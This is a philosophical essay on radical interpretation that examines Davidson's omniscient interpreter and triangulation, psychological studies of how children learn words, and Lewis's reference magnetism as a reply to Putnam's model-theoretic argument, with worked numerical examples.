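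But then it is unclear which kind of fact the omniscient interpreter's own beliefs are. Because she is omniscient, a causal law guarantees that if a cat is on a mat, she believes it is. They argue that such a law can connect only hard facts, whereas Davidson cannot treat any belief as a hard fact. He could avoid this problem by making her less than omniscient. The argument needs her to be right only about the things the speaker talks about, and she could be right about those without a law guaranteeing it.

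### Must a speaker be interpretable?

The sceptic can still ask why an interpreter must be able to discover what we believe. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in Davidson's writings something like a "bold conjecture" that our best judgements about what a person believes could not differ from what that person actually believes. We are supposed to know this without investigating anyone.

In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis looked for Davidson's reasons and found few. Those he did find themselves appeal to interpretation, so they assume what they are meant to support. On a more traditional view, which Ellis calls Cartesian, beliefs are internal states, and whether anyone else could discover them is a separate question. Ellis argues that Davidson begins by rejecting this view, but Ellis does not claim that it is correct.

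In 1973 Davidson wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but as Ellis notes, Davidson later gave up this claim. If it were true, every successful conversation would be evidence that speakers can be interpreted from scratch. Without it, ordinary conversation shows only that people can understand neighbours who share their language, which is much less than Davidson needs.

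The connection between belief and interpretable speech also led Davidson to deny that animals without language have beliefs. A man whose dog is barking up an empty tree will probably say the dog thinks the cat is up there. If the man is right, a creature can have beliefs without having any sentences for others to interpret.

The claim that interpretation requires agreement is also harder to defend when the interpreter is omniscient. An omniscient interpreter of the newcomer at the staged party would know that the other guests were actors, and she would know everything he had seen. If she followed Grandy's principle of humanity, she would attribute to him the false beliefs that anyone would form in his place. An interpreter who knows more about how people are misled needs less agreement with them to interpret them.

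Davidson could reply that the newcomer is still right about a great deal, for example that he is in a room with other people who are holding glasses. To test Davidson's conclusion properly, we need a deception that covers everything.

### The brain in a vat

Suppose scientists have kept a brain alive in a vat since birth. A computer sends it the signals that a brain in an ordinary body would receive, and no trees are nearby. The brain has experiences like ours and accepts "There is a tree". It seems to be wrong about this and about almost everything else.

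Davidson's answer depends on his view that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever normally causes it. A certain state of the computer normally causes the brain to accept "There is a tree." An omniscient interpreter would notice this, take the sentence to be about that state, and so count it as true. Hilary Putnam published a similar argument in 1981.

The answer does not work for a brain that scientists put in a vat last night, after thirty years of normal life. Its word "tree" got its meaning from real trees, so it is wrong when it accepts "There is a tree in front of me", and it is wrong about nearly everything else it thinks is happening around it. But it still has many true beliefs from those thirty years, such as that oaks lose their leaves and that Paris is in France, so most of its beliefs may still be true. Davidson could therefore be right that people are never mostly wrong,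 even if a person can be wrong about everything in front of them.

Barry Stroud thought that Davidson's conclusion was too strong. If interpreters can attribute beliefs only by finding most of them true, then nobody could ever discover that other people are mostly wrong, but that doesn't rule out that they are. Similarly, nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is," even though plenty of people don't believe it is raining when it is. Stroud still thought the weaker conclusion was worth having, since it would mean that a sceptic could never show that a particular community was mostly mistaken.

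The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Davidson gives another reason to find mass error puzzling. If most of our beliefs about the world were false, most of our beliefs about ourselves would be false too, including the belief that we have those false beliefs. Even so, according to the entry, this may not prove the sceptic wrong.

It also reports that Davidson came to regret using the omniscient interpreter because the example caused many misunderstandings. He later replaced it with triangulation, the idea that two creatures fix what their thoughts are about by reacting to each other and to a common cause. In "Afterthoughts" (1987) he wrote that he would no longer describe the 1983 essay as showing that "coherence yields correspondence". He also said he had never set out to refute the sceptic. He kept the conclusion that most beliefs are true, but now based it on his account of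 how beliefs get their content.

### What if 95 per cent of beliefs are true?

Davidson's conclusion is about a speaker's beliefs as a whole, so it guarantees very little about any one subject. A list of 10,000 of a community's beliefs might include 500 about each of twenty subjects, such as farming, the weather and disease. If 95 per cent of the listed beliefs are true, the 500 false ones could be the 500 about disease.

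| | Errors spread evenly | All errors about disease |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs about disease | 475 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| True beliefs about each other subject | 475 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| True beliefs overall | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,500 of 10,000 |

In both cases, a visitor who picks a belief at random from the whole list has a 19 in 20 chance of picking a true one. But in the second case, if he asks only about disease, every answer he gets will be wrong.

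In general, suppose a community has *N* beliefs and a fraction *e* of them are false. If *n* of the beliefs are about one subject, then:

*number of true beliefs about the subject ≥ n − eN*

Here *eN* is 500. If the community has 5,000 beliefs about a subject, at least 4,500 of them must therefore be true. If it has 1,000, at least 500 must be true, and if it has 500 or fewer, they could all be false. To guarantee that most of the 500 beliefs about disease are true, fewer than 250 beliefs on the whole list could be false, so the community would have to be right about more than 97.5 per cent of the list. For 20 beliefs about one particular fever, it would have to be right about more than 99.9 per cent.

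Davidson would not have accepted that a community could be wrong about everything concerning disease, since he thought that even mistakes require a background of true belief. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes his demand for "endless true beliefs" about a subject. Davidson wondered whether some ancient people believed that the earth was flat. He asked whether they were thinking about the earth if they knew nothing about a large, cool, solid body that travels round a very hot star.

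Davidson's claim that every subject needs a background of true beliefs seems too demanding, because people who were wrong about the earth could still pick it out by pointing to the ground under their feet. But even if he was right, the true beliefs can be very dull. People may know that a fever makes the skin hot, that blood is red and that the sick sometimes die. If 200 of a community's 500 beliefs about disease are like this, the other 300, about what causes and cures diseases, could all be false. If its beliefs on other subjects were true, the community would still be right about 97 per cent of the full list of its beliefs.

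### Noticing a shared mistake

In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson traces the idea of error to expectations that fail. Some monkeys make different sounds when they see a snake, an eagle or a lion, and the others run, climb or hide even if they haven't seen the animal themselves. Davidson didn't think monkeys had beliefs, but creatures that link one another's reactions to things in the world in this way come to expect an eagle when they hear the eagle call. Sometimes there is no eagle, and he thought such failures made room for the idea that a creature could be mistaken.

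Davidson acknowledged that one person may be right and everyone else wrong, and he denied that agreement defines truth. But when everyone shares a mistake, nobody's reaction stands out, so the community has to notice the mistake in some other way, such as through a failed prediction, a conflict among its beliefs or a measurement that doesn't fit them.

Predictions can seem to succeed when the belief behind them is false. European doctors bled patients for about two thousand years, and many believed that illness came from an imbalance of four fluids in the body. Many patients recovered after bleeding and would have recovered without it. If a patient died, the doctor could say the disease had been too strong.

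In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a doctor in Paris, compared 77 patients with pneumonia. Of the 41 bled in the first four days, 18 died (44 per cent). Of the 36 bled later, 9 died (25 per cent). The patients in the first group may have been sicker to begin with, and Louis himself continued to bleed patients. But nobody could have seen this difference by treating one patient at a time.

A false theory can also make accurate predictions. Ptolemy's astronomy put a motionless earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the positions of the planets well enough for astronomers to use it for over a thousand years. It also fitted what people could see. If the earth moved, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the others during the year, but nobody could detect this.

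Instruments eventually revealed the mistake. In 1610 Galileo saw with a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon, which Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets ruled out. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a star at about a third of a second of arc, far too small to see with the naked eye.

When beliefs conflict, people learn that something is wrong but not which belief to give up. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in 1937 how the Azande of central Africa put questions to an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. They then checked the answer with a second chicken, which sometimes contradicted the first. The Azande noticed these contradictions but concluded that someone had gathered the wrong poison, broken a taboo or used witchcraft against the oracle, and they went on consulting it.

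Astronomers have reasoned in the same way, so it would be unfair to call this simply irrational. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later explained a deviation in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and Newton's theory needed replacing.

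In each of these cases, the people who found a mistake relied on many other beliefs that were true. Louis had to be right about which patients had died and when their doctors had bled them. Galileo had to be right that his telescope showed what was in the sky. A community that was wrong about disease or the planets could therefore discover its mistake on its own, though it might take centuries, whereas one that was wrong about nearly everything would have nothing reliable to check its beliefs against. The historical cases don't refute Davidson, since all these people were right about a great many ordinary matters.

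It can also be hard to say how much a community got wrong, because that depends on what its words meant. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley made a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. The gas was oxygen, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Priestley sometimes used the phrase to refer to it. On that reading, much of what he said about the gas was true. One could instead say that he had no true beliefs about dephlogisticated air, because phlogiston does not exist.

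An interpreter can't count the doctors' belief that bleeding cures pneumonia as true by giving "blood" a new meaning in their medical theories. The doctors used the word for what came out of a cut finger, as everyone else did, so the new meaning would make them wrong about cut fingers.

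## Does a shared world fix what words mean?

Davidson's answer to the brain-in-a-vat sceptic relied on the view that our simplest beliefs are about whatever normally causes them. But every belief has many causes. When a child sees a table and says "table", light from a lamp has bounced off the table into his eyes and stimulated nerve endings that send signals to his brain. All of these events helped cause him to say the word, so Davidson needed a reason to think the word is about the table rather than the light or the nerve endings.

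Davidson's reason was triangulation, in which two creatures react to each other and to a common cause. He introduced the idea in "Rational Animals" (1982), developed it in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991) and "The Second Person" (1992), and collected all three papers in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, describes triangulation as a development of charity. The interpreter had assumed that the herdsman was reacting to the same goats as she was, and Davidson now wanted to explain why she was entitled to assume this.

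### Bells and nerve endings

One of Davidson's examples is a dog that gets food when a bell rings and soon salivates at the sound. We naturally say the dog is responding to the bell. But it would also salivate if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way, or if someone stimulated the right nerves directly.

| | Bell rings | Air vibrates at the ear | Nerve endings fire | Dog salivates |
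|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ring | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A recording of the bell | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Electrodes on the nerves | no | no | yes | yes |
| A bell behind thick glass | yes | no | no | no |

The dog salivates exactly when its nerve endings fire. Davidson conceded that if we had to choose the stimulus by looking at the dog alone, the best candidate would be the nearest cause, because something can always interrupt the causal chain between the bell and the dog.

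Quine chose near causes, since he defined stimulus meaning by patterns of stimulation. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, thinks a long debate with Quine over this choice led Davidson to triangulation. The choice affects how wrong a speaker can be. If stimulation alone determines meaning, two people with the same stimulations mean the same by "table" even if only one has ever been near a table, and the other could be wrong about almost everything around him.

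### Where two lines cross

Davidson compared the problem to judging distance. A person bolted to the ground can tell the direction of a tree but may not be able to tell its distance. With a second bearing from somewhere else, she can locate the tree where the two lines cross. For example, if two people stand 100 metres apart and each sees the tree at 45 degrees to the line between them, the tree is 50 metres from that line.

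The child's teacher adds a second line, from herself to the table, because she can see it too. She can also hear what the child says. Both of them find tables similar, and she finds the sounds he makes near tables similar. She can't see his nerve endings, and if she could, she might struggle to say what the patterns in them had in common, except that tables produce them. The causes of his reaction and hers meet at the table, so Davidson took the table to be what the child's word is about.

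The two people don't need to use the same word. Davidson thought that if the only two speakers in the world spoke different languages, one Sherpa and the other English, they could still understand each other.

However, they share other causes besides the table, such as the lamp and the carpenter who built the table. We can rule out the lamp because they react the same way to tables in daylight. We can't rule out the building of the table this way, because every table was made somehow. Davidson has to add that people naturally notice tables and group them together, and don't respond to tables' histories in this way. His argument therefore depends heavily on what people naturally find similar.

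He also thought that without a second creature, what the child was reacting to would be indeterminate, not just impossible to find out.

### A coin that isn't there

Fish in a school react to one another and to their surroundings, but Davidson did not think fish had thoughts. James distinguishes this basic triangulation from the linguistic kind, in which speakers communicate about what they are both reacting to.

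According to Davidson, a creature with beliefs must understand that it could be wrong. A sunflower that turns towards an artificial light has made a mistake by our standards, but it can't think that it has. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing, may be surprised. He would not be surprised if he merely stopped believing the coin was there. He has to realise that his earlier belief was false, which requires a belief about that belief and some idea of how things are regardless of what he thinks.

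Davidson thought people get this idea by communicating. Suppose the child says "table" in front of a wide stool, expecting his teacher to react the same way, but she shakes her head and says "stool". Once they can talk about the difference, they can ask which of them was right. It might be the child, if the teacher was standing too far away to see properly.

Davidson claimed that a shared cause determines what a simple word or thought is about, and also that a creature that has never communicated can't have any thoughts. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if children learn the word "table" when they and an adult are responding to the same table, something else might have given them thoughts about tables before they learned the word.

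### Rabbit, animal or food

Two people can agree about where a cause is without agreeing about which aspect of it matters. The rabbit in front of Quine's linguist, for example, is also an animal and something to eat. Davidson acknowledged that a cause is indeterminate in "width" as well as distance. He answered that the relevant aspect is the one that typically causes similar responses, and that other people judge which responses are similar.

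The linguist can make progress by looking at more things with the speaker. The table shows when the speaker would accept "Gavagai" under four different meanings.

| Meaning of "gavagai" | Looking at a rabbit | Looking at a hen | Looking at a carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | yes | no | no |
| Animal | yes | yes | no |
| Food | yes | yes | yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | yes | no | no |

The hen and the carrot are enough to distinguish "rabbit", "animal" and "food". But adding more objects would never rule out Quine's alternative, that the word means "rabbit parts". A shared cause also doesn't show whether a friend who calls a ketch a "yawl" is mistaken or uses the word differently.

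Both people may find it more natural to group whole rabbits than rabbit parts, but each might have done so without meeting the other, so it is unclear what the second person adds. In 2001 Peter Pagin questioned whether triangulation could determine meaning as Davidson hoped. In 2006 Jason Bridges identified two arguments in Davidson's work that thought requires triangulation, and rejected both because he thought they relied on an indefensible view of animal life.

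The example of a fox hunting alone makes this objection plausible. If a rabbit runs behind a bush, light from it no longer reaches the fox's eyes, but the fox runs round to the other side. It seems reasonable to say that the fox is chasing the rabbit and not a pattern of light, whether or not anyone is watching. Williams's appeal to biological functions could explain why.

Davidson would reply that any two events are alike in some respect, so the fox's movements count as the same response only from the point of view of someone who finds them similar. This reply is not very convincing. We may need an observer to describe the pattern in the fox's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the pattern depends on an observer.

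### Do creatures need thoughts in order to triangulate?

*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* describes the basic case of triangulation as two people talking about something nearby and responding both to it and to each other's similar responses. But people who are talking already have thoughts, and if triangulation requires thoughts, it can't explain how creatures come to have them. If it requires only reactions, like those of fish, nothing seems to determine which aspect of the shared cause matters.

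Verheggen and Myers, in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, defend Davidson against his critics. Verheggen, who wrote the part about language, accepts that reactions alone are not enough. She argues that speakers themselves determine which cause they are talking about, including how distant it is and which aspect of it matters. On her view, they come to understand the difference between being right and being wrong in the same process, and neither comes first. When the child and his teacher sort out whether the thing in front of them is a table or a stool, they settle what "table" applies to and also learn that someone can misapply it.

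This defence avoids the circle by giving up the attempt to explain thought in terms of something simpler. Davidson had given that up too, and said that we have no good vocabulary for describing a mind that is halfway to having thoughts. But it also makes triangulation less useful to a radical interpreter, who wants evidence she can gather before knowing anything about a speaker's thoughts.

The argument could still help Davidson in another way. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, points out that Davidson used radical interpretation to ask what it is for words to mean what they do. Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to accept his assumption that meaning is public, but he would have an argument for it if no one could mean anything without communicating.

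### A thinker who has always been alone

Davidson's stronger claim has the strange consequence that someone who grew up entirely alone could not think. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on earth and never meets another creature. Scientists watch him through one-way mirrors. One day Arthur heats a piece of metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds.

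Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson agreed that Arthur had beliefs if he was surprised, but held that only creatures that communicate have beliefs. So Davidson would have to deny that Arthur was really surprised, which is hard to accept if Arthur behaved as Weiss describes.

A solitary creature also seems able to compare different points of view. A castaway might see a stick that looks bent in water, run his hand along it and find it straight. He might also look at a tree from one side and then walk round to the other. Davidson's comparison with judging distance seems to support this, since one person can take both bearings by moving. Davidson could reply that the castaway would only be collecting more of his own reactions, with nobody to make them reactions to the same thing. But he admitted in "Rational Animals" that he did not know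 how to show that the idea of objective truth must come from communication, and he later wrote that his considerations were not "anything like a demonstration or proof".

Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show, at best, that a thinker must be able to triangulate. A lifelong castaway could then have thoughts if he could have triangulated with a sailor, even if none ever came. This seems a better conclusion, because Davidson himself regarded a speaker's dispositions as real features of "brains and muscles" and used them to say which language the speaker was speaking. It is hard to see why the castaway's dispositions should matter only once he meets someone.

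### How infants use what other people look at

Children learn words from people who share their surroundings. *Joint attention, triangulation and radical interpretation* (2004) interprets triangulation as joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing together. It argues that joint attention gives us a way to start working out what someone believes and what their words mean, even though belief and meaning still depend on each other.

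Infants start to follow other people's gaze before they can talk. In 1975 Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner had an adult make eye contact with an infant and then turn to look to one side. About 30 per cent of infants aged two to four months looked the same way on at least one of two trials, and all of those aged 11 to 14 months did.

In the early 1990s Dare Baldwin tested whether toddlers use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word means. She gave a child one unfamiliar toy and kept another in a bucket. While the child was looking at his own toy, she looked into the bucket and said a new word. If he connected the word with what he could see, he would choose his own toy when she later asked for the object by that name. Children of 18 and 19 months tended to choose the toy from the bucket. In a later study, Baldwin and her colleagues found that toddlers of about this age didn't learn the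 name of a toy they were looking at if the speaker was out of sight and gave no sign of attending to it.

These results support the idea that a shared cause helps a child learn what a word is about, but they don't show that children have no thoughts until they share attention with someone. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues hid a box behind a screen and made the screen appear to swing through the space where the box stood. Five-month-olds looked at this longer than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box. They seemed to expect the hidden box to still be there. Davidson could answer that they were startled, not surprised, but he would need evidence for the difference.

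### Learning words from many scenes

A learner can also compare several situations where the same word occurs. Suppose she hears "moop" and "tarl" while looking at a whisk and a clamp, and can't tell which word goes with which object. Later she hears "moop" and "fenn" while looking at the whisk and a funnel. Only the whisk was present both times she heard "moop", so "moop" probably means "whisk".

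Chen Yu and Linda Smith tested this kind of learning, called cross-situational learning, in 2007. Adults tried to learn 18 made-up words for 18 unusual objects. On each trial they saw two, three or four pictures and heard the same number of words, with nothing to show which word went with which picture. Every word occurred six times. In the test they chose one of four pictures for each word, so guessing would get about 4.5 of the 18 right.

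| Words and pictures on each trial | Trials | Possible pairs on each trial | Average words correct, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 4 | more than 16 |
| 3 | 36 | 9 | more than 13 |
| 4 | 27 | 16 | almost 10 |

In 2008 Smith and Yu gave infants of 12 and 14 months a simpler version of the task, with six words and 30 trials. Each trial presented two words and two objects. After less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the correct object when they heard its name.

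Nobody corrected these learners or reacted to anything they did. The recorded words took the place of another person's reactions to the objects, but the learners could not respond to the speaker. So people can connect a word with an object without mutual correction, at least if they can already tell the objects apart.

Ordinary scenes are much less helpful. Tamara Medina and her colleagues (2011) showed adults silent clips of parents talking to their toddlers, with a beep wherever the parent had used a particular word. At least half the viewers could guess the word in only about 7 per cent of the clips.

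People may also remember less from one scene to the next than the scores suggest. In 2013 John Trueswell and his colleagues showed people five pictures with each word and asked them to guess its meaning every time. Those who had guessed wrong did no better than chance when the word came up again, although the right picture had been there both times. They seemed to have kept a single guess and forgotten the alternatives. Daniel Yurovsky and Michael Frank later found that people do remember some alternatives, especially when there are few objects to keep track of.

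None of these experiments tests whether a learner takes a word to apply to a whole object or to an undetached part of one. Yu and Smith's pictures showed separate objects, and people chose among them in the test. Someone who thought "moop" meant "undetached whisk part" would also choose the whisk and be marked correct.

Children already prefer some meanings for a new word over others. Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson (1984) showed two- and three-year-olds a picture of something, such as a dog, and asked them to find "another one". The children could choose something of the same kind, such as another breed of dog, or something related, such as dog food. They chose the thing of the same kind 59 per cent of the time. When the experimenters gave the first thing a made-up name, such as "sud", and asked for another sud, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

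Davidson accepted that learning depends on preferences like these. He wrote that a teacher and a child must naturally group things in much the same way. Otherwise, the child's responses to situations the teacher finds similar won't seem similar to her. A child who always grouped dogs with dog food could see the same dogs as his teacher every day and still ask for a sud when he wanted food for one of them.

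## Does the structure of the world favour some interpretations over others?

A child and a teacher who group things in the same way may do so only because they are both human. David Lewis thought that some groupings are better than others, whoever makes them. On his view, goats resemble one another in a way that three goats, a teapot and the moon do not. He used this idea to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam that seemed to show that almost every theory is true.

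### How to make a false theory true

Suppose someone believes that there are dragons, that every dragon breathes fire and that no dragon is a fish. This theory is false. But we could interpret "dragon" as applying only to the Eiffel Tower, "breathes fire" to the Eiffel Tower and the moon, and "fish" only to the moon. All three sentences would then be true.

Putnam's model-theoretic argument generalises this trick. Any consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects assigned to the theory's words in a way that makes all its sentences true. If the world contains enough things, we can replace each object in the model with a different real thing and adjust the assignments to match. The sentences will still be true, so the theory is true under some assignment of real things to its words. Putnam's method can therefore turn false sentences into true ones, whereas the permutation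 of the rabbit, the owl and the stone left every sentence's truth value unchanged.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) explains why this is a threat. When a detective calls an unknown murderer "Jack the Ripper", the name refers to whoever did most of what the detective says Jack did. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. Global descriptivism is the view that all our words get their referents this way together, so that they refer to whatever makes our whole theory of the world true. But then no words already have referents that could limit the choice, and almost any theory would be true automatically.

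Putnam concluded that a theory passing every possible test could not be false. Lewis pointed out that Putnam's proof does not depend on the theory passing any tests, so it would also work for a theory about dragons. Lewis thought the conclusion was absurd and that something besides our theories must determine what words refer to.

An obvious suggestion is that "moon" refers to the moon because the moon causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. If we add "Words refer to what causes people to use them" to our other beliefs, someone can reinterpret "causes" and "refer" along with everything else. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to fit the actual causes, which don't change when someone reinterprets the word "causes", so making the added sentence come out true isn't enough.

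Lewis admitted that this reply would not win the argument, because Putnam could always ask what its words referred to. In a 1991 letter, Lewis said he would settle for a draw.

### Green and grue

Putnam's argument uses only a list of sentences that people accept. Davidson's interpreter also knows when they accept them, which rules out reading "dragon" as "Eiffel Tower" if they never use the word near the tower. But some strange meanings still fit all of that evidence.

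The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald anyone has examined so far is also grue. Goodman asked why these emeralds are evidence that all emeralds are green and not that all emeralds are grue, which would mean that any that nobody examines before 2100 are blue.

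An interpreter can similarly ask why "green" means green rather than grue, since everything people have called "green" so far has also been grue. Unlike a permutation, this reinterpretation changes the conditions under which whole sentences are true. If the emeralds still underground were blue, "All emeralds are green" would be false on the green reading and true on the grue reading.

We might reply that people would still call a newly dug green emerald "green" in 2101, so their dispositions show that they don't mean grue. But we could redefine "grue" so that grue things differ from green ones only in galaxies that nobody will ever observe. No speaker could then show by pointing which meaning was correct.

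### Balancing fit and naturalness

Lewis set out his answer in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox", crediting the basic idea to G. H. Merrill. On his view, properties differ in naturalness, the degree to which they mark real similarities between things. Other things equal, a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit its use. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism.

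For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones in physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these. He ranked being silver above being metal, being metal above being green, and being green above being grue. Even the grue things form a more natural group than most collections of objects.

This gives Lewis a reason to reject the permuted interpretations. The permuted "is furry" applies to whatever the function *f* pairs with a furry thing, so its definition includes the whole definition of "furry" and more. But Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, notes that this doesn't guarantee that Lewis can reject every permuted interpretation, because a permuted word might have a shorter definition that nobody has thought of.

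Lewis did not give a formula for balancing naturalness against fit, but a simple one shows how the method works. Suppose villagers use the word "dask" for lumps of shiny yellow stuff. An interpreter shows them 100 lumps, of which 44 are gold, 6 are pyrite (fool's gold) and 50 are clay or copper. They call the gold and the pyrite "dask" and nothing else. Let *F* be the percentage of their answers that a meaning makes correct, *L* the length of its shortest definition in basic physical terms, and *w* the weight we give to naturalness:

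*score = F − wL*

The lengths in the table are invented, and real ones would be far greater.

| What "dask" might mean | *F* | *L* | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 94 | 4 | 92 | 90 | 14 |
| Gold or pyrite | 100 | 12 | 94 | 88 | −140 |
| Having mass | 50 | 1 | 49.5 | 49 | 30 |

If naturalness counts for little, "dask" means "gold or pyrite" and the villagers made no mistakes. If it counts for more, "dask" means "gold" and they were wrong about six lumps. If it counts for too much, "dask" means "having mass", although they refused to apply it to half of the lumps. Lewis had to explain why people had words for sticks and cats long before they had words for the properties of quarks, which are more natural. He answered that the correct interpretation is the one that is best overall, and it may not assign the most natural meanings.

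It is unclear what determines the weight. Lewis said that the terms of the trade-off are vague and that this leaves moderate indeterminacy. In this example the vagueness may be harmless, since "gold" comes out best for any weight between 0.75 and about 14.7. But we still need a reason to think the true weight is in that range. That reason can't be that it gives the answer we expect, since the theory is supposed to explain why that answer is correct.

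The result also depends on how we score the interpretations. Suppose we use the number of correct answers rather than the percentage, and show the villagers 1,000 lumps in the same proportions. "Gold or pyrite" is now ahead by 60 instead of 6, so "gold" wins only if the weight is above 7.5. With a weight of 1, the interpreter would switch from "gold" to "gold or pyrite" just because the sample was larger.

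In practice she could heat the lumps, since heated pyrite smells of sulphur. If the villagers then said that those six had never been dask, their use of the word would favour "gold" without any appeal to naturalness. Naturalness matters most where no such test is available. It may not help much with Quine's example, since Lewis thought undetached rabbit parts were only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

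### Simple in which language?

Measuring naturalness by the length of a definition makes it resemble simplicity, and Williams argues that this is the best way to understand Lewis. Scientists prefer simple theories that fit their data, and the correct theory of a language could likewise be the one that best combines simplicity with fit. On this view, Lewis was applying to meaning the same standard he already used to say which generalisations are laws of nature.

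How simple a theory is depends on the language we state it in. Even a complicated theory of physics can be replaced with the short sentence "Something is P" if we define "P" to apply to exactly the things that exist in worlds where the theory is true.

The same problem affects "grue". Suppose a thing is bleen if either someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" could define our word like this:

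*A thing is green if and only if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or it is bleen and nobody does.*

For speakers who learned "grue" as a basic word, "grue" needs no definition and "green" has the long one. Computer scientists sometimes measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be greater than the difference between "green" and "grue". Simplicity alone fails in a similar way when people try to infer someone's values from behaviour.

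Lewis avoided this by requiring the basic words to stand for fundamental properties, so that the world determines which language we use to measure simplicity. Van Fraassen notes in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997) that this requires a real division between natural classes and arbitrary ones. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that anyone who takes physics at face value should accept the division. That reply is good for mass and charge, but it is less clear that physics also ranks colours.

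### Does naturalness apply to words or to beliefs?

Perhaps naturalness affects what words mean only by affecting what people can reasonably believe. Weatherson interprets Lewis this way in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Suppose a woman who has seen many green emeralds says, "All emeralds are green." Her evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the unseen ones are green, but not that they are blue. Lewis's version of charity favours reasonable beliefs, so we should attribute to her the belief that all emeralds are green, not that they are all grue (green if seen, blue otherwise). Her listeners would also be foolish to conclude that the unseen emeralds are blue. Since sentences get their meanings from conventions that connect them with beliefs, her sentence is about green.

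Weatherson thinks this requires a different kind of naturalness. Colours are not fundamental in physics, but people easily generalise about them. Being an electron is far more fundamental, yet he doubts that anyone could generalise about electrons so easily without first learning that they are a natural kind. *Epistemological Naturalness* (Drobňák 2018) describes the contrast as one between the length of a definition and the amount of evidence needed to form a belief.

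Schwarz's *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) gives naturalness an even smaller role. When a woman orders mushroom soup, we could interpret her as wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis would reject this interpretation partly because it involves an unnatural property. Schwarz replies that we already know people don't want such things, so we may not need a general rule about naturalness. In *Against Magnetism* (2013), he argued that there was no evidence Lewis had ever accepted reference magnetism. On his view, Lewis, who had once criticised his own work in an article published under his cat's name, was only helping Putnam's opponents with a theory he did not hold.

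Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, looked through Lewis's letters for evidence of his view. In 1988 he wrote, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", meaning that words refer to whatever makes our theory true once we exclude very unnatural candidates. In 2001 he wrote that, except in trivial cases, fairly determinate thought or language "requires reference magnetism". These letters are strong evidence that he meant what he had published.

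Schwarz objected that on their account naturalness only breaks ties between grammars that give every sentence the same truth conditions, and he asked what problem that would solve.

The answer depends on whether we want an interpretation to settle what words refer to or only the truth conditions of sentences. Interpreting a word as "green" rather than "grue" changes the truth conditions of sentences that contain it, so a rule about reasonable belief can choose between the two. The permutation that makes "Flo" refer to the owl leaves every sentence's truth conditions unchanged, so excluding it would take a direct rule about reference. Lewis wanted to exclude it, whereas Davidson was content to leave reference open.

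### Could "beer" refer to a number?

Williams's main objection is that Lewis's rule could favour an absurd interpretation. If the beliefs that people consider too obvious to question are consistent, and could all be true in a world with a finite number of things, then we can make them all true by interpreting them as being about numbers. For example, if people believed only that something is a dog and something isn't, "dog" could apply to 0 and not to 1. For a richer set of beliefs, we could give each predicate a list of the numbers it applies to.

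These lists would be extremely long, but so would definitions of "dog" and "table" in terms of fundamental physics. Since the numerical interpretation is not a modified version of the ordinary one, it need not be longer. Suppose all the lists together take a billion symbols and the physical definitions take 400 million, so the ordinary interpretation is favoured. Now imagine a world just like ours except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, which makes every physical definition three times as long. The definitions now take 1.2 billion symbols and the lists still take a billion, so the numerical interpretation is favoured. Even if the lists were much longer, we could imagine enough further layers of particles to make the definitions longer than the lists.

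In such a world, which Williams calls Pythagorean, people would act exactly as we do but their words would refer to numbers, because of particles too small to notice. Our own world might be like this, since nobody knows how long the definitions are. Williams concludes that Lewis's rule needs substantial changes. One could say that some larger things, such as animals, also share perfectly natural properties, so their definitions need not go down to the smallest particles, but he thinks this is a lot of metaphysics to accept just to solve a problem about meaning.

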